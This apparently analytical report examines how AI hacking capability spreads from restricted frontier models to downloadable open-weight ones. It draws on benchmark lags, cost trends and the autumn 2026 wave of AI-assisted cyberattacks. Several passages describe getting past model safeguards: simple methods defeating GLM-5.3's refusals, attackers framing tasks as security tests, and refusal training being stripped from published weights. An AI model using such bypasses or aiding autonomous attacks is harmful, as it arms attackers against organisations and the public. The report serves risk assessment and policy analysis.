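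Part of the price decline comes from competition reducing profits. Any company can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both the science and mathematics tests, or about 3.2-fold after removing the effect of cheaper chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gives this last figure half the weight in its combined estimate of efficiency progress.

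Earlier estimates were higher. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes a drop of more than tenfold in the price per token at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025, and the underlying study found declines of up to 1,000-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the gap to newer models using many more tokens to answer the same question, so the drop in price per token overstates the saving. Their own figures also depend on choosing models that offer good value. Across all open-weight models, including poor-value ones that an attacker would have no reason to choose, the price of achieving a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the interval includes a price increase.

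### From the frontier to a gaming computer

A more direct measure of diffusion is the time it takes for frontier performance to fit on hardware that an individual can buy. Epoch AI used Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card that cost under $2,500. Its memory can hold a model of up to roughly 40 billion parameters, compressed to about half a byte per parameter, with room to process about 8,000 tokens. Epoch AI fitted one trend to the best models that fit on such a card and another to the best models of any kind, then measured the time lag between the two trends.

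The average lag was 6.3 months on a composite index, just over seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months in votes by users comparing answers. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, and LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% in July 2025.

The user votes may be closest to practical usefulness, since developers of small models often tune their models to particular tests. Long tasks are a further problem because models that reason at length can write 20,000 tokens, and the memory needed for this would reduce the largest model that fits from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. The data also end in August 2025.

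Newer figures cover open-weight models of any size, most of which need more than a gaming card. Since January 2026, the best of them have been four months behind the best closed models on average, according to Epoch AI's index of overall capability, though the lag in hacking ability is longer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the overall gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Tests may have overstated open-weight models' abilities more in the past than they do now. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of early 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that sharply increased Anthropic's revenue.

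### A $100 million capability

If the cost of a capability falls by a factor of r each year, the number of years it takes to fall from $100 million to $100,000 is

ln(1,000) / ln(r)

At threefold a year, this takes about 6.3 years. The other rows of the table use an estimate of algorithmic progress multiplied by 1.3 to account for cheaper hardware.

| Yearly fall in training cost | Basis | Cost after two years | Years to reach $100,000 |
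|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Round figure | $11 million | 6.3 |
| 3.9-fold | The 2024 estimate for pre-training | $6.6 million | 5.1 |
| 13-fold | Ho's best guess in 2026 | $590,000 | 2.7 |
| 2.6-fold | Low end of Ho's range | $15 million | 7.2 |
| 65-fold | High end of Ho's range | $24,000 | 1.7 |

Under the best current estimate, the wait is less than three years instead of more than six. The range is wide, but even at the slow end a small company can afford the capability within a decade.

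Sotos's formula uses the number of actors, and nobody has measured how that number depends on these costs. A fall from $100 million to $100,000 lets a great many more organisations afford the capability, while a fall from $100 to 10 cents adds hardly anyone, because most people who wanted it could already pay. The number of actors therefore can't keep growing as fast as costs fall.

### Retraining, distillation, theft and download

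The table assumes that each actor trains a model from scratch, which is often the slowest and most expensive way to get a capability. Most people pay for access to a closed model instead, but only routes outside the developer's control matter for a hazard floor.

An actor who retrains needs chips, data and engineers, but no help from the original developer. Knowing that something is possible also helps. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although little information was public. After OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, several other companies followed within months. Epoch roughly estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took a tenth of o1's compute.

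Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes only about four billion tokens of text. MiniMax, one of three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distilling its Claude models, may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

However, the student has to be large enough to perform well. R1 scored 80% on competition mathematics problems, while its distilled versions scored 73% with 32 billion parameters, 56% with 7 billion and 29% with 1.5 billion. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

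Distillation also depends on access to the best models, which frontier developers can restrict. Estimates of catch-up include savings from distillation, so costs might fall more slowly if developers restricted that access. It is hard to know how much more slowly, since some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find rapid progress.

Anyone who steals a frontier model's weights gets its capability immediately. Pilz and colleagues consider rival companies, states and major terrorist groups capable of attempting this. Falling training costs do not affect this route, which depends on the developer's security.

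Downloading an open-weight model is the easiest way to obtain a given capability. Fast Company Middle East reports that Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of a comparable model in Anthropic's Opus series, and that others quickly compressed it into a version that runs locally without an internet connection. There was no suggestion that Z.ai had copied Anthropic's model.

Individuals can download a capability long before the table would suggest. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. In June 2024 Google released Gemma 2 27B, which fits on one gaming graphics card. It scored 36% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 31% for the version of GPT-4 from a year earlier, and did slightly better in users' votes. By the threefold rule, training a model of this quality still cost far more than $100,000, but anyone could download Gemma 2 without paying that cost because Google already had.

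### What could slow the spread

Some kinds of performance have a ceiling. Software that reads handwritten digits has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further improvement is worth little. This limits the performance effect but not the access effect, so smaller actors catch up with the leaders. A ceiling therefore does nothing to prevent a hazard floor and may even raise it, because defenders can no longer count on having a better model than the attackers, though they can still run more copies of their model.

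The leading developers' growing spending is a better reason to expect delay. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The leading developers also now publish less about their methods, so others have to rediscover them. These trends raise the initial cost of each new capability, but they don't make existing ones more expensive.

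Suppose the cost of the largest training runs also rises fourfold a year. If the cost of a fixed capability falls 13-fold a year, a capability that arrives one year later takes about six and a half months longer to fall within any given budget. If the cost falls 3.9-fold a year, it takes about a year longer. Defenders would have more time to prepare for each new capability than for the last, unless someone stole the weights or released a comparable model.

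*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is the most serious challenge to the table. The 2024 estimate implied that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Experiments that removed individual improvements from small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding other improvements from the literature still left the total under a hundredfold.

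Researchers found that the efficiency gain from better algorithms depended on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They extrapolated a total gain of 3,360-fold for the training runs of 2023, most of it from the transformer. For very small training runs, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in ten years, less than hardware did.

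If this is right, the cost of a frontier capability could fall quickly at first and then more slowly, because each improvement shrinks the training run and later improvements help smaller runs less. Past rates might not carry over to new capabilities either, because a developer who already uses a transformer can't gain again by switching to one. For the same series of models, measured efficiency can grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs but not grow when compared with ordinary transformers.

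However, the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude and omits the reasoning training introduced since 2023. Running costs also kept falling in 2024 and 2025, when nearly all the leading models were already transformers, which is a further reason for doubt. Scale dependence is a good reason to distrust a projection that the cost will fall smoothly from $100 million to $100,000, but it doesn't show that the cost will stop falling.

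Training also takes skill, and the final run is only part of the cost. Epoch AI's figures show that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, spent much more on experiments than on final training runs. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the two combined. Ho doubts that copying and distillation can fully make up for such a gap, although distillation may narrow it severalfold. But he is asking whether these companies can compete at the frontier. For a hazard floor, they only need to reach the capabilities the leaders had some months or years earlier, and if one of them publishes the weights, others can use the model without the skill needed to train it.

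They still need hardware to run the model, and the newest capabilities can be expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of getting the best available score on their tests rose three- to eighteenfold a year, as models grew and reasoned for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on the reasoning test ARC-AGI. At that price, the weights would be of little use to most individuals. If the price fell five- to tenfold a year, the same task would cost $3 after three to four years.

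## From Claude Mythos Preview to open-weight models of similar skill

How far a capability spreads depends on who publishes it as well as what it costs. The spread of hacking ability in 2026 is a well-measured example. In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a model that could build complex software attacks on its own. By November, anyone could download models that performed about as well on several tests.

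### A restricted model in April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It is a general-purpose model, but *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called it "strikingly capable" at computer security. Anthropic's researchers worried less about its ability to find vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software, than about its ability to write exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). A primary reason for restricting access was that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the components of an attack and then combine them into a complete one.

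According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the pace of AI progress suggested that many other models would eventually match Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Anthropic therefore offered the model first to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could start repairing software before attackers had anything similar.

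AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in May that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. That version was also the first model to finish a second simulated network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but never finished the second network, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

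Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that its launch had caused no disaster. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. GPT-5.5's uneventful launch offers limited reassurance, because the public version had safeguards and OpenAI could monitor how people used it.

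### AISI's measurements in July

In July, AISI published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking. It tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, two candidates for the best open-weight model available, on short tasks and on simulated networks.

The 70 short tasks covered skills such as finding flaws, analysing programs and breaking encryption. Eighteen were within reach of a technical person with little security experience, 25 suited someone with one to three years in the field, 19 required three to ten years, and 8 required more. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI chose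 these 70 tasks from a set of 96 to allow comparison with older results. The matches were the same on the full set, with a limit of 50 million tokens per task.

On The Last Ones, each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model even at release.

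AISI combined these results to estimate a lag of 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. The table uses the developers' advertised prices and, for the short tasks, compares each pair of models only on those that both solved every time.

| Models compared | Average cost per short task | Cost of one full network attempt |
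|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | $6.12 and $15.17 | $46 and $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 | $0.28 and $12.50 | $1.19 and $85 |

DeepSeek is about 45 times cheaper on tasks it can do, but an attacker can't complete the steps of a network attack that are beyond the model by running it more times. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ from these figures.

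AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. The networks also had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model stalled, AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or had lost track of a long task. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also could not predict whether they would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring.

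### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The next result suggested that they might not do so soon. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US standards agency NIST, published a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The main measure in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. NIST reported that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can take over the target, while the strongest models achieved it for an average of 20 flaws. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives Kimi K3's overall score as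 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

Kimi K3 was much closer to American models on general tests. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for hacking help, so a company that trained its model on Claude's answers would collect few examples of that skill. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Moonshot has not published its training data. If it is right, filters on a closed model can slow the spread of a particular ability, but they can't stop it because a developer can train the ability in another way.

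Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On 14 August the company announced that the model was good enough at finding and exploiting flaws to justify holding back the weights for two weeks. Selected security partners had access during that time. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify them, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes.

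By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws and confirm that they are real. That was slightly above the 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, well below Mythos 5's 78.0%. Baptista and Chen also report a timed test of building attacks. After two hours, GLM-5.3 had finished 105 tasks and Mythos 5 had finished 181. After six hours, the totals were 130 and 247, so the gap had grown from 76 tasks to 117.

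Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with the older Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%) (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. On this test, the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview was available to download less than five months later, though the models may differ on other tasks. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI's own assessment, published on 17 September, which found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

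Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple methods got past them 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the test, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on. The researchers conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though it can also help defenders.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and Moonshot and benefits if customers and governments think their models are unsafe, which is a reason to want independent confirmation, especially of the safeguard result. The capability result is less convenient for Anthropic because it suggests that a free model can do much of what its own restricted model did. CAISI sells no models, though it is an agency of a government that sees China as a rival in AI. Its earlier test of GLM-5.2 found a similar weakness, with the model refusing most openly malicious questions but none of ten exploit-building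 tasks.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro in November

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and promised the weights by 4 November. The company describes it on its Kimi website as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with the best closed model of June on three new simulated networks, which were better protected than The Last Ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed results.

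| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: a small company with antivirus software on every machine; the model starts inside | Completed 3 of 10 attempts; average of 20 steps out of 23 | Completed 2 of 10 attempts; average of 19 steps |
| Doing Life Advanced: patched machines; the model starts outside with no passwords | Completed 1 of 10 attempts | Completed none of 10; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
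| Zero Energy: no known way in | Completed none of 12 attempts | Completed none of 12 attempts |

AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test. It left Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it, and the model refused nothing.

Kimi's lead on the first two networks is weak evidence of greater skill, with only ten attempts each. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Twelve failures in a row on Zero Energy don't rule out a success rate of 20% there. AISI therefore calls the models comparable and doesn't rank them. The tests again had no active defenders and no penalty for raising alarms. The networks had no cloud services, and AISI had planted a route through the two that Kimi completed. AISI did not test exploit development, where Kimi K3 had been very weak in July, so it is unclear how much of that weakness remains.

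Each successful attempt cost about $42, but an attacker would also pay for the failed ones. If failed attempts cost the same, one success would cost about $140 on the first network and $420 on the second, and more if failed attempts run longer. A criminal group could easily afford either sum, although a real company might notice the failed attempts.

### How to calculate a lag

Researchers calculate a lag by giving an open-weight model a set of tests, finding the earliest closed model that did equally well, and counting the months between their releases. CAISI first combines the results of many tests into one score, using a method that accounts for each test's difficulty and is similar to the one Ho and colleagues used for general capability. On CAISI's scale, a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

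The table collects the main results, most of which AISI and CAISI measured directly. The GLM-5.3 row gives the time from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the publication of GLM-5.3's weights.

| Open-weight model | Closed model of similar skill | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models of January to September 2025 | Various | AISI's internal hacking tests | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | AISI's short tasks | 5 months |
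| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Not a single model | CAISI's tests in several domains | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | AISI's short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | CAISI's hacking tests | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | CAISI's tests in several domains | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Anthropic's exploit test | About 4½ months |
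| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | AISI's new networks | About 4½ months |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts that model four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. Epoch AI's figures instead show a longer lag in hacking than in general ability. Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.3 differ even within hacking. The model reached the level of Mythos 5 at finding flaws in about two months, but had not reached it at exploiting them.

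Developers can also train their models to do well on public tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI built its own private software test and found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on it than the older Opus 4.6. A lag estimated only from tests the developer chose will therefore usually be too short.

The lag also depends on which dates are used. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag is four and a half months if measured to its October release, but closer to five if measured to the publication of its weights, which is the date that matters for a hazard floor. The starting date is just as debatable, because Anthropic had Mythos Preview before announcing it and the public never had unrestricted access to it.

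Measuring on release day also makes the lag look shorter than it usually is, because open-weight models improve in jumps and the lag grows by a month every month between them. If no better open-weight model had appeared for two months after GLM-5.2, the four-month lag would have grown to six. Defenders can use the average lag over time to estimate how long they usually have, and the shortest lag to estimate the least time they might have.

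### A constant lag and a rising level

The gap AISI measured in December was within the range it had measured in July. That does not mean the danger from open-weight models had stayed the same. If C(t) is the ability of the best closed model in month t and the lag is L months, the best open-weight model has ability

O(t) = C(t − L)

If the lag L stays constant, open-weight models match each improvement in closed models L months later. They stop improving only if closed models stop improving or L grows by a month every month.

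AISI tracks progress by the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they would take a human. According to Yellow, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. If open-weight models continue to trail the leading models by the same amount of time, the length of the tasks they can complete would grow in a year from one hour to 2.8 hours at the slower rate, or to 5.9 hours at the faster one.

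Faster progress also widens the capability gap that a fixed lag produces. With a lag of four and a half months, the best closed model handles tasks about 1.5 times as long as the best open-weight model does at the slower rate of progress, and 1.9 times as long at the faster rate. This gives defenders with access to closed models a larger advantage, but the weaker models that everyone else can download also improve faster.

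The tests show the same pattern. In June, the best open-weight model stalled partway through a network with almost no protection. By November, another could sometimes complete one with antivirus software and basic security settings. But closed models had moved ahead again. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Zero Energy, where both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed. Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to reach that level during 2027. If they lag by four to seven months, counted from the start of December, they would reach it between April and July.

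### Why publication is irreversible

Publishing the weights ends the developer's monitoring, filters and bans, because these work only while every request passes through computers the developer controls. The developer also can no longer repair safeguards when someone defeats them or, as a last resort, withdraw the model.

The quality of an open-weight model's refusals matters less than it seems to, because people who have the weights can often remove refusal training. Strong refusals mainly hinder people who use a hosted copy. AISI found no refusals to remove in Kimi K3.1 Pro. Researchers are working on safeguards that would still work after a model's weights are published, but current ones offer little protection.

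A developer can't recall a model's weights after release, because they are an ordinary computer file that anyone with a copy can pass on. GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Changing the licence later would not stop people who ignore it.

The same permanence is one of the main attractions of open-weight models for honest users, because no company can change or discontinue a model they depend on. They can also keep their data private. AISI recognises these benefits but concludes that publishing a highly capable hacking model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". That risk can still fall as people repair the software that such a model could attack, but nobody can make the model unavailable again.

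Publishing a model's weights, unlike delaying their release, therefore can't be undone. Z.ai could have extended its two-week delay at any time before the weights came out, but not afterwards. Tests on release day also don't set an upper limit on what people will eventually do with a model. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 further to make the much stronger K3.1 Pro, and others with enough computing power can do the same with any weights they have downloaded.

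Hardware still limits who can run these models privately. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, about 70 times as many as fit on the gaming card in Epoch AI's study, and GLM-5.3 has eight times as many as fit. Someone without a large server has to rent one or pay a company that hosts the model. That company could monitor and ban customers, but a banned customer can take the same weights to another host. A commentary on the legal and security site Lawfare argues that keeping models like Mythos 5 from criminals is "an unwinnable battle", so governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has one on a desktop computer.

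## The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 as a test of the argument

A test on a simulated network can show whether a downloadable model can attack a company, but not whether people will use it against real companies. The first evidence of such use came in autumn 2026. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, and free tools for running automated attacks were spreading at about the same time. Reported attacks then rose sharply, though none came close to a catastrophe.

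### What rose

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The agency blamed "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that security teams wrote to test their own defences. A user names a target and a goal, and AI agents look for weaknesses, try to exploit them and change tactics when something fails. The NCSC said attacks had become cheaper largely because attackers could combine these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models.

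The rise took time to become visible. On 3 November, experts had still not seen attacks increase to match the surge in newly found software flaws, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC said the increase had begun in September.

The most common framework was Artex, which a Chinese engineer had published for free. The FBI found that some attackers using it went from choosing a target to controlling privileged accounts in under three hours (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) reports that one group used Artex against more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October. The engineer withdrew Artex on 8 October, but others had copied it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427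 Artex control panels visible on the internet by late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of the panels belong to security researchers.

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting governments, police forces and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. It did not name any victims or say how many incidents there had been. The American cybersecurity agency CISA said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, as Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

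Japan has better figures because companies there must report a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. The table uses *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a statistical release from Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. The figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms.

| Month in 2026 | Reports of unauthorised access | Reports per day | More than 1 million people affected | Number affected unknown |
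|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 | 197 |

The daily rate in early October was about nine times the rate from April to June. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that AI tools are thought to have helped in many of the breaches, but the regulator's figures do not record which ones.

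October also brought a run of serious software flaws that became known as "Black October". Two flaws called PHP2Shell, in the programming language behind many websites, were rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity, and news of them leaked before fixes were ready (The Hacker News, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code, had two flaws rated 10, and hackers used one of them against the Alpine Linux project (Arghire, 2026, *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux*). People usually report flaws so that someone will repair them, and the Linux kernel project alone patched over a thousand in October. Black October is therefore good evidence that people were finding flaws faster, but much weaker evidence that they were doing more harm with them.

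### The spring forecasts and Lambert's reply

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it warned that if such abilities spread, the fallout "could be severe" for economies, public safety and national security. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos".

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert disagreed, in a post that Blanco dates to 6 October. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month by then, and Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that even if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that such a leak would have caused more incidents, but that it would have sped up existing trends rather than caused a step change in risk. He thought the people warning about open-weight models had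 made a falsifiable prediction of unprecedented harm and were likely to be wrong.

On 30 October, after the Black October cyberattacks began, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it". He expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, and was no longer sure that "fine" described it. He gave more credit to those who had soberly predicted a period of instability. But he still thought people were good at muddling through, and noted that the chaos had so far been confined to organisations running large digital products.

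Lambert's original claim about public evidence was accurate, but that evidence lagged behind events. Japanese companies were filing their 830 reports in the same fortnight that he published the claim, and the figures came out only at the end of the month. GLM-5.3's release is also a poor test of what would have happened if attackers had had the model in April. By the time its weights appeared, defenders had had access to Mythos Preview for more than four months and, according to Fasano and colleagues, had used it to find over 10,000 vulnerabilities. Attackers with GLM-5.3 in April would have found more of those flaws unrepaired.

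The warnings are also hard to score, because "could be severe" is compatible with almost any outcome and Wiblin gave no threshold for a disaster. An earlier NCSC assessment more specifically forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. That forecast was much milder than a prediction of disaster, and it was close to what happened.

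### Open-weight models or resold access

Artex works with almost any model, including Claude and GPT. When the FBI examined attackers' copies, it found that Chinese models were the most common and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The Flash models were capable and cheap, and had no observable guardrails when attackers described the task as a security test. Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, these findings suggest that open-weight models mattered. But attackers can also rent DeepSeek's models online, and the companies that rent them out might have offered them cheaply even if the weights had stayed private.

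Amazon found other groups that stole the keys customers use to pay for AI models, then used those keys to run more attacks and steal more keys. This harm is not part of the hazard floor if the model is closed, because its developer can cancel a key or ban an account. None of the agencies has published figures that separate attacks using open-weight models from attacks using stolen access.

Many attackers chose the Flash models, which were cheaper than GLM-5.3 but weaker at hacking. They did not need the advanced exploit-building that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But software could now search continuously for a forgotten key or an unprotected interface at very low cost. This fits the hazard-floor argument better than it fits the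 spring warnings about Mythos.

### More attacks or more reports

Some of the recorded rise may come from detection and reporting. Automated attacks are noisy, so defenders notice them more easily than they notice a careful human intruder. A Japanese company and its contractor may both report the same incident, and an attack on one supplier can produce many reports. For example, an attack on Plaid's KARTE service on 13 November led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies (Jiji Press, 2026, *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan*). In early October, 24% of reports omitted the number of people affected, compared with 6% from April to June, which suggests that companies were still working out what had happened.

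Other counts show a smaller rise. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026) gives 193 incidents at Japanese companies in October, 2.4 times September's total, while the regulator's daily rate rose about fivefold over the same period.

Better reporting is unlikely to explain all of the increase. Large breaches are hard to overlook in any month, and Japan had 22 reports of breaches affecting more than a million people in 16 days, compared with 19 in the previous six months. Some of the 22 may share a cause. Security companies also told Sabin that they had never seen so many active attacks, and that some firms were turning away victims because they had no staff available. These companies profit from alarm, but they lose revenue when they turn away customers, so they probably wouldn't do it just to create alarm.

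### The trend before the autumn

Attacks were already increasing before strong hacking models could be downloaded. The NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to September 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Kaye, in *UK faces surge in major cyber attacks, NCSC warns*. Japan had 1,256 reports in its 2025 fiscal year (Xinhua, 2026, *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April*), or about 105 a month, and the monthly average had already reached 171 by the spring of 2026.

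From June to September, Japanese reports grew by about 18% a month. Had that trend continued, there would have been about 185 in the first 16 days of October. The other 645 or so exceed the trend, but they don't measure AI's contribution, because AI may have driven some of the earlier growth and some of the October excess may be duplicate reports or unrelated to AI.

Not all of the disruption in November can be attributed to AI. Officials attributed most of the widespread American outages to technical faults. Investigators saw no sign that AI was involved when an unknown group infected about 178 major websites with software for stealing cryptocurrency. Switzerland had confirmed only five attacks involving AI agents by early December.

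The combined evidence makes it very likely that attacks really increased and that AI tools caused a substantial part of the increase. It is unknown how much of that part depended on published weights.

### From ordinary attacks to catastrophe

Even a large rise in data theft need not raise the hazard floor, which concerns catastrophe. Let λ be the number of attacks a year and q the probability that any one of them causes a catastrophe. The hazard rate is then λ × q, which is Sotos's formula with attacks in place of people. But q may be different for the new attacks:

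hazard = λ_old × q_old + λ_new × q_new

If the new attacks are all thefts that could never grow into a catastrophe, q_new is zero and the hazard doesn't change, however many there are.

The size of q depends on the distribution of losses, especially its tail, the rare losses far larger than the rest. A common assumption is a power law, in which the probability that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest loss counted and a larger α makes large losses rarer. The table illustrates this with m = $1 million and a catastrophe defined as a loss above $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output.

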